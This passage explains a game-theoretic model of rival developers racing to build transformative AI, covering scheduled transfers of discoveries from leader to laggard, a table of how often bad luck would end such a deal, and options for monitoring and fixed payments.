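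A fixed schedule can also fail when both sides are honest. If the leader makes no discoveries for a long time, its scheduled transfers will eventually leave it with nothing that the laggard doesn't know. The laggard can't tell whether a leader that misses a transfer is unlucky or cheating. If the laggard forgave missed transfers, a dishonest leader could always blame bad luck, so the deal has to end in either case.

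The table shows how often this would happen to a leader that starts two discoveries ahead. As in the earlier numerical case, there is a 40% chance of a discovery in each period and a 10% chance that any discovery is transformative AI. The figures follow from the model's rules but aren't in the paper, and they assume that neither side wants to break the deal.

| Time between transfers | Leader's average number of discoveries in that time | Chance that bad luck ends the deal before transformative AI |
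|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 0.8 | 45% |
| 3 periods | 1.2 | 8% |
| 4 periods | 1.6 | 1% |

Less frequent transfers make the deal less vulnerable to bad luck, but they let the leader pull further ahead. The laggard then becomes less of a threat, so the leader may stop sharing.

Real discoveries don't come in equal units, so the two sides would also need a practical rule for what to transfer. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a timetable. The laggard would still need a way to tell whether the leader had left out something important.

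Closer monitoring could solve that problem, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing rivals' capabilities can make a race either more or less dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and Trager attribute this to the model's assumption that each team knows exactly what it must do to overtake the other. They expect information to be more helpful while nobody knows what building transformative AI will require. An inspector could limit the danger by reporting only whether the leader had kept the agreement, not how far ahead it was.

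A developer could also promise to pay a rival a fixed sum every year. To check this promise, the rival wouldn't need to know whether anyone had built AGI or how much profit the developer had made. But before winning the race, the developer could probably afford only a tiny fraction of the prize.
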